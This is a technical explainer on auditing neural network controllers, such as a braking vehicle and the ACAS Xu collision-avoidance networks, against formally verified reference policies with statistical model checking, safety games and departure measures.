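# Auditing neural network controllers against a formally verified reference policy by statistical model checking

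## What is compared, and why sampling is used

An audit of a neural controller against a reference policy estimates how often, and in which situations, the controller chooses an action that the policy rules out. A neural controller is a trained network that maps the observed state of a system to the next control action. A reference policy is a rule for choosing actions, with a proof that it satisfies a stated property in a stated model, for instance that a vehicle never hits the obstacle in front of it. The auditor presents the same states to both, counts the disagreements, and uses the count to compute a bound on the probability of disagreement. Much of this happens in simulation and belongs to statistical model checking, which estimates the probability that a system satisfies a formal property by simulating it many times.

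Besides the two controllers, the audit needs a plant, a simulator and a property to check. The plant is the system being controlled, such as a vehicle, a chemical reactor or an aircraft. In discrete time, it evolves as x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), where x_k is the state at step k and u_k is the controller's action. The plant and controller form a feedback loop because each action changes the state the controller acts on next. A single bad action may therefore do no harm because later actions correct it, or it may take the system into states that did not occur in the network's training.

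The simulator is a program that computes f and any random disturbances in the model. A run is one simulated execution, from an initial state to a time limit or a final state. The property is a statement that is true or false of each run. Engineers write such statements in temporal logic, which *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes as ordinary logic with added operators such as "next", "eventually" and "always". A safety requirement typically has the form "always p", where p is a condition on a single state.

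### Why a network replaces a proved controller

Running a formally verified controller directly is simplest, but engineers replace it with a neural network when it takes too long to compute an action or too much memory to store.

Model predictive control can be too slow to run in real time because the controller solves an optimisation problem at every step. It plans a sequence of inputs over some horizon, applies the first, and starts again from the new state. Robust versions plan with margins wide enough to absorb any disturbance up to a stated size, and theorems guarantee that the plant then stays stable and within its constraints. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, trained networks to imitate controllers of this kind. On a drone model with a time step of 50 ms, the optimisation took up to 214 ms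 on a laptop, while the network took at most 2 ms.

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which tells pilots and unmanned aircraft how to turn or climb away from other traffic, needed too much memory. Its designers computed a score for every manoeuvre in every situation on a fine grid and stored the scores in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the table for horizontal manoeuvres took up hundreds of gigabytes, and still more than 2 GB after the designers had thinned it by a factor of 180, while the paper's neural network needed 2.4 MB. The flight management computer has to hold this data, and a recent one has 512 MB of working memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

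The ACAS X tables are optimal for their model and certified for use, but this does not prove them safe. Controllers that do have a proof also run into memory limits. *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (2023) identifies memory as a main bottleneck in deploying controllers that are correct by construction because an algorithm derives them from the specification.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compressed the tables without a network. They stored the advice in each 944 MB table exactly, in less than 3 MB, by using graphs that merge the repeated parts of a decision tree. The graphs omit the scores behind the advice, so they cannot yet handle encounters with several intruders. Christensen and colleagues keep the network and add a small lookup table with the right answer for every grid point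 where the network is wrong. Both methods require the reference to be a finite table, so they do not apply to a predictive controller or any rule over real-valued distances and speeds.

Once a network replaces the verified policy, the proof covers the system only in so far as the network does what the proof assumed. Average agreement is a poor guide to whether it does. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 widely used ACAS networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99% of states where no manoeuvre is advised, but in only 57 to 70% of states where a turn is ordered. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94% agreement on turns for a single larger network, so compression does not necessarily produce so large a gap. Because most states need no manoeuvre, an overall average would have hidden the gap. The audit therefore has to find where a network departs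 from its reference as well as how often.

### The braking example

A vehicle moves at up to 20 m/s towards a stopped obstacle. Every 0.1 s its controller reads the distance d to the obstacle in metres and the speed v in metres per second, then either coasts at constant speed or brakes at 5 m/s². The safety property is "always d ≥ 0", so a vehicle that comes to rest exactly at the obstacle counts as safe.

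Braking from speed v to a standstill takes v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres. A vehicle that coasts until the next decision first uses up another 0.1v metres. The reference therefore allows coasting only when

d ≥ v²/10 + 0.1v,

and otherwise prescribes braking. At 20 m/s the line lies at 40 + 2 = 42 m. A rule this cheap needs no network to replace it, but every number in it is easy to check by hand. It also has a serious relative: *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) presents a safety controller that compares the distance ahead with the minimal safe distance for one decision cycle and brakes if the distance is too short. Its safety proof was carried out in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion.

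When the vehicle is 43 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, the reference policy allows it to coast. If it coasts, a tenth of a second later it is 41 m away, still moving at 20 m/s, and needs 40 m to stop. It now has to brake, and if it keeps braking, it stops 1 m short of the obstacle.

If the decision falls at 41 m and 20 m/s, on the other side of the line, the reference prescribes braking, which again leaves 1 m to spare. A network that coasts here reaches 39 m with a stopping distance of 40 m, so it can no longer prevent a collision. Even with full braking from there, the vehicle hits the obstacle at √(400 − 390), or about 3.2 m/s.

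A network could easily learn a line that is slightly off, for example by coasting whenever d ≥ v²/10 and so leaving out the term 0.1v. It then disagrees with the reference only in a strip 0.1v metres wide, which is 2 m at top speed. If an auditor draws d uniformly between 0 and 100 m and v uniformly between 0 and 20 m/s, the network departs from the reference in 1% of the sampled states. If the auditor instead starts each run at 100 m and 20 m/s and lets the network drive, the vehicle coasts down to 40 m in steps of 2 m, coasts once more, and hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s in every run. The same network therefore has a departure rate of 1% of states or 100% of runs, depending on what the auditor draws.

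### From a decision process to a Markov chain

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions and a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Most versions also include a reward for each action, which matters for training but is not needed for the audit. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the braking example, a state is a pair (d, v), and coasting leads from (d, v) to (d − 0.1v, v) with probability 1, so only the starting state is random. On a wet road, where a brake command sometimes has no effect, braking in a given state would have two possible successor states.

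A policy π assigns an action π(s) to each state s. A network fits this definition because it takes the state as input and rates every action, and the controller carries out the one with the highest rating (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023, *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*).

The decision process alone does not fix the probability of a collision. At 41 m and 20 m/s it offers two actions, one of which leads to a crash, and it contains nothing that says which of them the vehicle will take. All one can compute from it is the smallest and the largest collision probability over all possible policies. With a particular network in charge, the choice disappears and the transition probabilities become

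P_π(s′ | s) = P(s′ | s, π(s)).

A Markov chain is a model with states and transition probabilities but no choice of action. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) states formally that applying a policy to a Markov decision process induces a Markov chain with no nondeterminism. Given a distribution of starting states, the events "this run ends in a collision" and "the network departs from the reference at some point in this run" then each have one definite probability, which simulation can estimate.

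The step works only if the network stays fixed, because retraining produces a different chain with different probabilities. It also works for a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one decision to the next, if the state includes that memory.

### Exhaustive and statistical model checking

Model checking in its original form is exhaustive. A program explores every possible execution of a finite model, including those too rare to appear in simulation. As Manganaris and colleagues put it, the program either confirms that all executions satisfy the specification or returns a counterexample, an execution that violates it. Versions also exist for models with probabilities and for models with clocks, known as timed automata.

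The drawback is state-space explosion, in which each added variable multiplies the number of states in the model. If distance is measured to the nearest centimetre up to 100 m and speed to the nearest 0.01 m/s, the braking example has about 20 million states. Adding a second vehicle with its own distance and speed raises this to about 4 × 10¹⁴.

The network is also hard to verify formally. Christensen and colleagues report that the computation needed by Reluplex, an early solver for proving properties of networks, grows exponentially with the size of the network. They add that formal tools have been used to prove selected properties of collision-avoidance networks, but not agreement with the whole policy. They checked agreement by brute force at every grid point of the reference table, which meant 53,792 points for each of 40 networks in the horizontal system and about 4 million for each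 of nine in the vertical one. For a reference table of that size, checking every point is better than sampling. However, the result holds only at the grid points, and a real aircraft is nearly always between them.

To avoid sampling error when the reference is continuous, Alsmeier and colleagues cover the state space with training points so densely that the network's output cannot differ much from the reference's between neighbouring points. A reactor model with only four state variables required 6.4 million points, and for a given spacing the number grows exponentially with the number of variables. The guarantee also requires a bound on how fast the reference's output changes from state to state. They estimated this bound numerically using 10,000 points, so the guarantee still depends partly on a sample.

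Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a property holds by sampling runs of the Markov chain instead of exploring every state. It simulates n runs, counts the k runs that satisfy the property, and reports k/n as an estimate of the true probability p. The estimate is within ε of p with probability at least 1 − α, which can also be expressed as a confidence interval. The required n depends on ε and α, not on the number of states. For ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, a standard bound gives about 18,400 runs, whether the model has 20 million states or infinitely many. Mazouni and colleagues point out that the method can treat the network as a black box but needs an executable formal model of the problem.

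Sampling cannot establish that a network behaves correctly in every state, and engineers who certify aircraft systems object to it for this reason. Julian and colleagues simulated ten million encounters and still wrote that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in all possible states. Christensen and colleagues reject statistical testing as a sufficient basis for certification because no finite test set covers a complete, potentially large input space. A network that fails in one run out of a million will most likely pass 18,400 runs without a failure. Sampling can, however, support a claim about probability under a stated distribution, for example that at most one run in a hundred contains a departure. This is more than falsification offers, because a search for a single counterexample gives no guarantee when it finds none.

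### The steps of an audit

The steps come from separate published works. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018) takes a robust predictive controller as its reference, designs it to tolerate an error of a chosen size, and uses a validation sample to bound the difference between network and reference. According to Alsmeier and colleagues, a network that fails validation in this line of work gets more data and more training. The simulation of whole runs under a network's control comes from statistical model checking. Combining these steps with a rule for allocating a limited number of samples gives the following procedure.

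1. Fix the network. The auditor freezes the weights and also the code around them, such as the scaling of inputs and the rule for ties between actions.
2. State the reference and its scope. For the braking rule the scope includes a stopped obstacle, speeds up to 20 m/s, a decision every 0.1 s and brakes that deliver 5 m/s².
3. Define a departure. Here it is a decision to coast when d < v²/10 + 0.1v.
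4. Choose the distribution from which to draw states or runs. The network that left out the term 0.1v shows how much hangs on this choice, so the auditor makes it before seeing any results.
5. Divide the sample budget, the total number of states or runs that the audit can afford, among regions of the state space. A strip along the braking line deserves more samples than the open road at 90 m.
6. Sample. In each region the auditor draws states or runs, queries the network, and checks its actions against the reference.
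7. Report bounds on the departure rate, for each region and overall, with the distribution and the confidence level beside them.

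## The reference policy and what its proof covers

A formally verified policy comes with a model of the plant, a property, a set of initial states, and a proof that every run of the policy in that model from any of those states satisfies the property. For the braking rule, the model is the vehicle introduced above, with error-free readings of distance and speed and brakes that deliver exactly 5 m/s². The property is "always d ≥ 0". The initial states are those with a speed of at most 20 m/s and d ≥ v²/10, which leaves the vehicle enough distance to stop.

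The margin, d − v²/10, is the distance that would be left if the vehicle braked to a standstill now. Braking for 0.1 s from speed v covers 0.1v − 0.025 metres and lowers the speed by 0.5 m/s. This shortens the stopping distance by (v² − (v − 0.5)²)/10, which is also 0.1v − 0.025 metres, so the margin stays the same. It also stays the same below 0.5 m/s, where the vehicle stops within the step. Coasting reduces the margin by 0.1v metres, and the rule allows it only where the margin is at least that large. A margin that starts at zero or above therefore never becomes negative, and neither does d, which is at least as large as the margin. The states with a non-negative margin form the safe region.

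The proof depends on each part of the model. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². A vehicle that follows the rule and starts braking 41 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s now needs 50 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover this vehicle because it assumes stronger braking.

### One action, several, or the best one

A single-action reference gives one action for each state. A permissive reference gives a set of allowed actions, and the proof covers every controller that always picks from the set. The braking rule is permissive because it allows both coasting and braking when d ≥ v²/10 + 0.1v, and only braking in the rest of the safe region. If an engineer turned it into the single-action rule "coast whenever coasting is allowed", the action of a network that brakes early at 80 m would differ from the reference,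 even though braking there is safe.

An optimal reference picks the action with the best expected result under a stated score, such as the lowest probability of a collision. Its proof shows that no other policy scores better in the model. The reference can still lead to collisions, because even the best available policy may be dangerous.

Some permissive reference policies allow more than others. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) calls a policy maximally permissive if it satisfies the property and its runs include those of every other policy that satisfies it. For safety properties on a finite model, such a policy is unique if it exists, and it depends only on the current state. An algorithm can find it in time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions.

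### Solving a safety game

That algorithm treats the problem as a game. The controller chooses actions, and an opponent decides everything the controller does not, always to the controller's disadvantage. The computation starts with W₀, the set of all states that satisfy the safety condition, and then repeats one step:

W_{i+1} = the states in W_i with at least one action that leads only to states in W_i, whatever the opponent does.

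Each round removes the states from which the opponent can force the system out of the current set. If the model is finite, the rounds must end, and the remaining set is the safe region. In each state of this region, the reference policy allows every action that is certain to keep the system inside the region.

A coarse version of the braking problem illustrates the rounds. A vehicle is d cells from the obstacle and moves at 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. In each step, it first moves forward by its speed. If the controller coasts, the speed stays the same. If the controller brakes, the opponent chooses whether the speed falls by 1 or by 2, though never below 0. This choice represents how well the tyres grip. The vehicle collides if it has to move more cells than it has left.

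The first round removes the states (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2), written as (d, v), because the next move ends in a collision. The second round removes (2, 2). From there the vehicle moves to d = 0, and even if the controller brakes, the opponent can limit the reduction in v to 1, leaving the vehicle in (0, 1), which the first round removed. The state (3, 2) remains because braking leads at worst to (1, 1), and braking again stops the vehicle at (0, 0). A third round removes nothing.

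| Speed v | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 2 | Safe region | Coasting allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | d ≥ 0 | d ≥ 0 |
| 1 | d = 0 | none | d ≥ 1 | d ≥ 2 |
| 2 | d = 0 and d = 1 | d = 2 | d ≥ 3 | d ≥ 5 |

With good grip, the vehicle in (2, 2) would have stopped in time. The algorithm removes the state anyway, and would do so even if the chance of poor grip were one in a million, because the probabilities of possible outcomes make no difference in a safety game.

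### References from the UPPAAL tools

Two tools in the UPPAAL family, which is built for timed automata, produce references this way. *SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how they work together on a cruise control problem, in which a car follows another as closely as is safe. UPPAAL TIGA drops the probabilities from the model and solves the resulting timed game, which gives a permissive safe policy. UPPAAL Stratego then restores the probabilities and uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to look for the policy that keeps the car closest, among those the permissive policy allows. The first result can serve as a permissive reference and the second as a single-action one.

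Stratego produced the cruise control policy as a list of almost 6 million configurations, which Ashok and colleagues turned into a decision tree with 2,713 nodes while keeping the safety guarantee. Because a game played at decision times can miss a collision between two decisions, they also used a numerical method with guaranteed error bounds to cover the time in between.

*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025) presents a third tool, which produces shields. A shield is a permissive policy that normally runs alongside a learned controller and blocks any action outside the allowed set. An audit can use the same set as the reference without blocking anything.

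Coshy divides a continuous state space into rectangular cells and plays the safety game on the cells. It should count cell B as reachable from cell A if some point in A can reach some point in B, so that it allows an action only if the action is safe from every point in the cell. A theorem in the paper extends the guarantee from cells to individual states. Because an action must be safe from every point, a coarse grid allows too few actions. In the braking example, cells 1 m/s wide would be useless because a brake command reduces speed by only 0.5 m/s per decision. A vehicle near the top of its speed cell is still in that cell after braking, so the opponent can put it back at the top each time, and it never slows down in the game.

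The theorem assumes that the list of reachable cells is complete. No algorithm can always compute that list for the general systems that Coshy accepts, so the tool estimates it. Coshy places a grid of points in each cell, with n evenly spaced points along each dimension. It simulates from each point until the controller's next decision and records the cell where the simulation ends. If the plant behaves randomly, Coshy repeats each simulation m times. For their main example, a bouncing ball that a player must keep in the air, Brorholt and colleagues used n = 3 and m = 1, so the tool ran nine simulations to represent the infinitely many points in each cell.

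This is harmless when the worst point of a cell is one of its corners, as in the braking example, because the sampled points include the corners up to a tiny offset. In other systems, the worst case may lie between the sampled points or depend on a rare random outcome. If the simulations miss a transition, the opponent has a move in reality that is absent from the computed game, and the shield may allow an unsafe action. The paper describes the computed transitions as an underapproximation and warns that the method may miss corner cases.

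As a check, Brorholt and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs for each of four models and observed no unsafe runs. For a policy trained under the ball's shield, the probability of failure within 120 seconds is therefore at most 0.00053, with 99% confidence. This bound applies only to that policy, because a network that also stays within the shield but prefers other allowed actions will visit other states, where a missing transition may matter. A Coshy shield is therefore well tested but not formally verified. A more cautious method computes a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), which introduced the approach behind Coshy, compared the two methods and found the cautious one effective but unable to scale.

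### Optimal policies from value iteration

Probabilistic model checking keeps the probabilities that a safety game discards. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of a collision that any policy can achieve from state s. Value iteration, the standard way to compute it, sets V₀ to 1 in collision states and 0 elsewhere, and then updates every other state by

V_{i+1}(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_i(s′),

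where the sum runs over all successor states s′. Once the values settle, the action that attains the minimum in each state gives the optimal policy, with some care where several actions tie.

Suppose that in the coarse braking problem a brake command reduces the speed by 1 with probability 0.9 and has no effect with probability 0.1. In a safety game, the opponent can make the brakes fail every time, so every state with a moving vehicle is outside the safe region. Value iteration still distinguishes these states by their probability of collision, V. In (1, 1), braking fails to stop the vehicle with probability 0.1, so V = 0.1. In (3, 2), braking leads to (1, 1) with probability 0.9 and otherwise to (1, 2), where a collision is certain, so V = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. Two cells further back, in (5, 2), V is about 0.02.

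Here the optimal policy is to brake whenever the vehicle is moving. A designer who wants the vehicle to make progress adds a penalty for braking, and the optimal policy then brakes less often, at some risk of collision. A network that reproduces an optimal policy perfectly has the same collision probability as that policy. Experiments that compare networks with optimal policies therefore measure lost performance more directly than lost safety.

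*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) proves that, in general, no shield can both guarantee a probabilistic property, such as "the probability of a collision is at most 0.5", and leave every safe policy unchanged. In the paper's counterexample, chance leads to one of two states, each of which offers a harmless action and a dangerous one. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the states stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both fails with certainty. Whether the dangerous action is acceptable in one state thus depends on what the policy would do in the other, which the same run never visits. An auditor who works with a probabilistic property therefore cannot expect to find a permissive reference that gives one correct set of allowed actions for each state.

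### Control envelopes from a theorem prover

Both methods so far need a finite model or a finite grid. A theorem prover such as KeYmaera X works directly with the equations of motion. In its logic a safety claim has the form

p → [α]q,

which Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, explain as follows: every run of the program α that starts in a state satisfying p ends in a state satisfying q. The formula p describes the initial states, α contains the policy together with the physics, and q is the property. If α can stop after any number of steps, the claim covers the whole run.

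The result is often a control envelope, a family of controllers that all provably meet the objective. This gives a permissive reference in the form of a formula. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) derives one for a train at position p with speed v and braking power B, which must stop before a point e. The key condition is v² < 2B(e − p), which uses the same stopping distance as the braking example but holds for any B. It assumes that the train can react at any moment. A controller that decides only every 0.1 s may coast only if there is also room for the distance 0.1v that the train travels before the next decision.

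A claim of this form is true if the program has no runs, so a controller whose conditions rule out every action counts as safe. The proof must therefore also show that some action is always available. Jeannin and colleagues ensured this in their aircraft model by always letting the system keep its current advice.

Such proofs used to need an expert, which limited how many reference policies were available. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5 propose proof steps, run them in KeYmaera X and revise them after each failure. The system proved all five test problems, none of which KeYmaera X's own automation could solve, and derived control envelopes for four. One of the five had taken a human expert three days. KeYmaera X checks every step, so it won't accept a false proof, though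 the language model's mistakes can delay a correct one.

### States and goals that the proof leaves out

A safety proof does not apply outside the safe region. At 39 m and 20 m/s, both coasting and braking end in a collision, so a permissive reference allows neither. Braking is better because it lowers the impact speed, but that judgement comes from common sense or an optimal policy rather than from the proof. The written rule "otherwise brake" still applies here, and an auditor could easily assume the proof covers it. The auditor should therefore count disagreements in such states separately.

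A run without departures from a permissive reference establishes safety, but not that the system will eventually reach its goal. Suppose the vehicle has to come to rest within 5 m of the obstacle. The braking rule allows it to brake at 100 m, stop 60 m away and stay there forever.

A policy for such a goal can also be impossible to follow. Under UPPAAL TIGA's policies for these goals, the controller must either wait or act as soon as possible. *Controller Synthesis for Parametric Timed Games* (Dahlsen-Jensen, Fievet and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the controller may act only once a clock has passed 1. There is no first moment after 1, so no run that reaches this point complies with the policy, and an auditor would count every possible network as wrong there. The paper's own policies allow the controller to act at any time within a stated interval. They limit this freedom by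 keeping two of the instructions in the example separate, because a controller could obey a merged instruction and still go round a loop for ever without reaching the goal.

### ACAS X

ACAS X shows what can go wrong when a reference policy is authoritative but has no safety proof. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process. They gave a large negative score to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. They also gave a small negative score to every alert, because pilots are less likely to accept a system that interrupts them often. An optimisation then computed a table of expected scores. In flight, the system interpolates between table entries and issues the advice with the highest score. The table is therefore optimal for a compromise between safety and few alerts.

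Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, tested the version of ACAS X for vertical manoeuvres against an independent standard. For each piece of advice, such as "do not climb", they worked out the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it cannot come too close to the other aircraft, and proved the result with KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X. All the verified ACAS X models depend on the definition of this region (*Refactoring-as-Propositions*, 2026). The team wrote the definition in two equivalent ways. One quantifies over all future times and is easier to use in the proof. An audit needs the other, which consists of plain inequalities that a computer can quickly check for a given state.

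They then compared the table's advice with the proved regions at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. Assuming the pilot takes three seconds to react, the table's advice lay outside its safe region at 2.3% of the points, about 15 billion, even though safe advice was available. The remaining 97.7% include the points where no safe advice was available, so they are not all safe.

In one case, the pilot is climbing and the other aircraft is descending from 1,200 ft above. On their original courses, they would have passed through the same altitude safely. Following the table's instruction not to climb, the pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the two aircraft nearly collide. The cause was largely an inaccurate estimate of the time left before the aircraft met, which the developers began correcting.

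Many of the 15 billion cases were less serious, because the proof assumed that the pilot follows the first advice forever, whereas ACAS X can change its advice every second. In 2016 Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second, more lenient condition, which accepts advice as long as later advice can still correct it. The number of violations fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The table had not changed, so the choice of reference alone cut the count by a factor of at least 16.

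Both analyses assume that the other aircraft flies in a straight line and that the system has exact position data. They also check only the grid points, not the interpolated advice between them. Their conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary, so a violation may be harmless.

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, gives horizontal turn advice and is the source of the 45 widely used networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined these networks in a closed loop, where each turn changes the network's next input. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder on a straight course, all of which favour the system. Starting from all possible collisions, they computed the states one second earlier, rounded them to a grid, and ran the networks to check whether they would order the turn that leads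 to the collision. They repeated this until they found no earlier state that led to a collision, or reached one where the aircraft were still out of range.

The search usually found a collision in under a minute, and the collisions also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turns it back into it. Bak and Tran proved the system safe in a restricted case, where it rounds its inputs and its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, but they found another collision at 964 ft/s. Random simulation would have had trouble finding that collision, because in 150 million simulated encounters of the same type, with the aircraft also approaching each other in height, none occurred when the system's own aircraft was flying faster than 343 ft/s.

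Bak and Tran ran only the networks, not the tables, so their result does not show how many of the collisions the compression introduced. One collision appears to come from the system's limited range, since the network orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range and the aircraft is too slow to get away. Another probably comes from a jump in the network's input, where the angle to the intruder wraps round from −180 to 180 degrees. An audit against the table would count only disagreements between the network and the table, so it would miss any collision caused by advice that the network had copied faithfully. The regions that Jeannin and colleagues formally verified provide a permissive reference for vertical advice in straight-line encounters, but they do not cover the horizontal turns of ACAS Xu.

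## What counts as a departure from the reference

Five measures of departure from the reference are common, and a network that looks nearly perfect under one of them may still crash most of the time.

| Measure | A departure occurs when | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Different action | the network's action differs from the reference's | one action from each controller |
| Action outside the allowed set | the network's action is not in the set that a permissive reference allows | the network's action and the set |
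| Numerical distance | the two actions, as numbers, are further apart than a tolerance | one action from each controller and a tolerance |
| Loss of value, or regret | the network has a worse expected score than the reference | a score and a way to compute its expected value |
| Different outcome | a run satisfies the property under one controller but not under the other | a whole run of each controller |

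All five assume that actions take effect on time, although a brake command that arrives late can also cause a collision.

### How each measure can mislead

The simplest method is to count how often the network and the reference choose different actions, but this gives every disagreement the same weight. Suppose a vehicle can pass an obstacle equally safely on the left or the right. If the reference always goes left and the network always goes right, they disagree every time, but the disagreement does no harm.

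High agreement can be just as misleading. Suppose the network replaces the term 0.1v with 0.09v instead of leaving it out, so that it coasts whenever d ≥ v²/10 + 0.09v. It then agrees with the reference in 99.9% of states drawn uniformly from distances up to 100 m and speeds up to 20 m/s, because the two disagree only in a strip 0.01v metres wide. But if each run starts at 20 m/s from a random distance between 98 and 100 m, about 89% of runs end in a collision with the obstacle.

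This happens because braking lowers the speed but leaves the margin unchanged. With a margin of 1 m, for example, the reference brakes until the speed has fallen to 10 m/s. The network stops braking at 11 m/s and coasts for 1.1 m, which leaves it 0.1 m short of the distance it needs to stop. Most runs pass through the strip this way at some speed. The impacts are gentle, at 1.4 m/s or less, but every one violates "always d ≥ 0".

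A permissive reference solves the left-or-right problem because it allows both. The number of departures depends on how cautious the allowed set is. At 41 m and 20 m/s, a vehicle whose brakes deliver 8 m/s² instead of 5 needs only 25 m to stop. Coasting there would be harmless but would still count as a departure.

Steering angles and braking forces are continuous, so a network almost never outputs exactly the same value as the reference. The auditor can instead measure the distance between the two values, but a larger distance doesn't always mean a more dangerous action. Suppose the reference steers 10° left to avoid an obstacle, and steering 10° right would be just as safe. Steering right differs from the reference by 20°, while driving straight, which would cause a crash, differs by only 10°.

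Tests of driving networks confirm that distance is a poor guide. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that a network with very low prediction error can drive catastrophically badly, while one with a higher error may drive well. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven driving systems. The system whose planned paths were closest to the recorded ones had the second-worst score when it drove by itself in simulation, though seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate correlation between path distance and driving score. However, a score that checks each plan for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as their driving scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

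The direction of an error can matter more than its size. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested three driving models on turns the models normally completed, but rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction. Each model failed roughly a fifth to a third of the turns when the car was rotated to one side, and none when it was rotated to the other. The side that caused failures differed between models.

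The same numerical error can also have different effects in different machines. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analysed robots in which a network sets target positions and a simple feedback loop moves the robot towards them. In the standard model of such a loop, position errors grow with the loop's stiffness and shrink with its damping. Ranking two robots by their networks' error on test data can therefore put them in the wrong order.

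If the reference is a robust predictive controller, the auditor can set the tolerance to the input error that its proof covers. The auditor then checks whether the error lies in an allowed set instead of measuring a distance.

Loss of value weighs each error by its consequences, but it can score minor delays and rare collisions the same. Suppose a run loses 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for each second of delay. A network that adds two seconds of delay to every run and a network that causes a collision in one run out of 500 both lose two points on average. An auditor who cares about safety therefore needs the collision probability as a separate figure.

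Comparing outcomes measures what matters in the end, but it can miss a bad decision that happens to turn out well. Suppose that in nine runs out of ten the obstacle is a parked car that drives away in time. A network that never brakes then has the same outcome as the reference in those nine runs, although it coasts where the reference requires braking.

### The sampling distribution is part of the definition

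For a permissive reference that allows the set A(s) in state s, the departure rate of a network π is

ε_D = P(π(s) ∉ A(s)), with s drawn from the distribution D.

Without D, the rate has no definite value. For the network that learned 0.09v, the braking example gives these figures, with runs that start between 98 and 100 m and last about 70 decisions:

| States drawn from | Share of decisions on which the controllers disagree | Share of runs with a disagreement |
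|---|---|---|
| the whole rectangle, uniformly | 0.1% | does not apply |
| runs of the reference | about 3% | 89% |
| runs of the network | about 1.3% | 89% |

The figure for the network's runs counts only the first departure in each run, because the vehicle is then outside the safe region and further counting is pointless. The reference stays in the safe region and often passes through several states where the network would have coasted, so the rate for the reference's runs is higher.

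Uniform sampling is easy and reaches states that ordinary runs miss, but it also draws many samples from states that hardly matter. In the braking example, about 13% of the rectangle lies outside the safe region, and much of the rest is open road where both actions are allowed. The result also depends on the choice of variables. If the auditor draws v² uniformly instead of v, fast states become more common and the network's departure rate rises from 0.10% to 0.13%.

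The states the reference visits are often already available as training data or stored runs. But a good controller rarely gets into trouble, so few of these are states from which the network would have to recover. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that fitting a network to an expert's runs certifies a match only near those runs.

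Gao and colleagues measured this effect in a driving model, using a recorded human driver instead of a formally verified reference. The model's plans strayed more than 1 m from the human's path in 2 to 3% of frames when it planned from positions the human had reached inside a junction, and in 12% when it drove on from its own positions. Four models planned 86 to 95% of turns correctly from recorded positions, but completed only 9 to 68% when they drove by themselves. This second comparison involves different turns and different simulators, so the change in visited states may not explain the whole gap.

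The states that matter in use are those the network visits. Sampling them takes more work because the auditor has to simulate the network in its environment and repeat this after every retraining. The auditor still has to choose a distribution of starting states, because a network audited only with obstacles that first appear at 100 m may behave differently when one first appears at 45 m.

### From departures to safety

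A low departure rate is useful for safety only if a run without departures is certain to be safe. That follows from three premises.

1. The proof holds in the simulated system. From every state in the safe region, each allowed action leads to another state in the safe region, whatever the disturbances.
2. The run starts in the safe region.
3. The reference is memoryless, so the allowed set depends only on the current state.

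Consider a run of the network. By the second premise, it starts in the safe region. As long as the network chooses allowed actions, the first premise keeps the next state in the region too. The third premise means that it makes no difference who chose the earlier actions, so the argument applies again at every step. The run therefore stays safe until its first departure, and a failure can happen only in a run that contains one:

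P(failure) ≤ P(at least one departure).

Each premise can fail in practice. Weak brakes on a wet road make the first false, so a run without departures can end in a collision. A run that starts at 39 m and 20 m/s violates the second. A rule such as "coast at most three times in a row" violates the third, though the auditor can fix this by adding the number of recent coasting decisions to the state.

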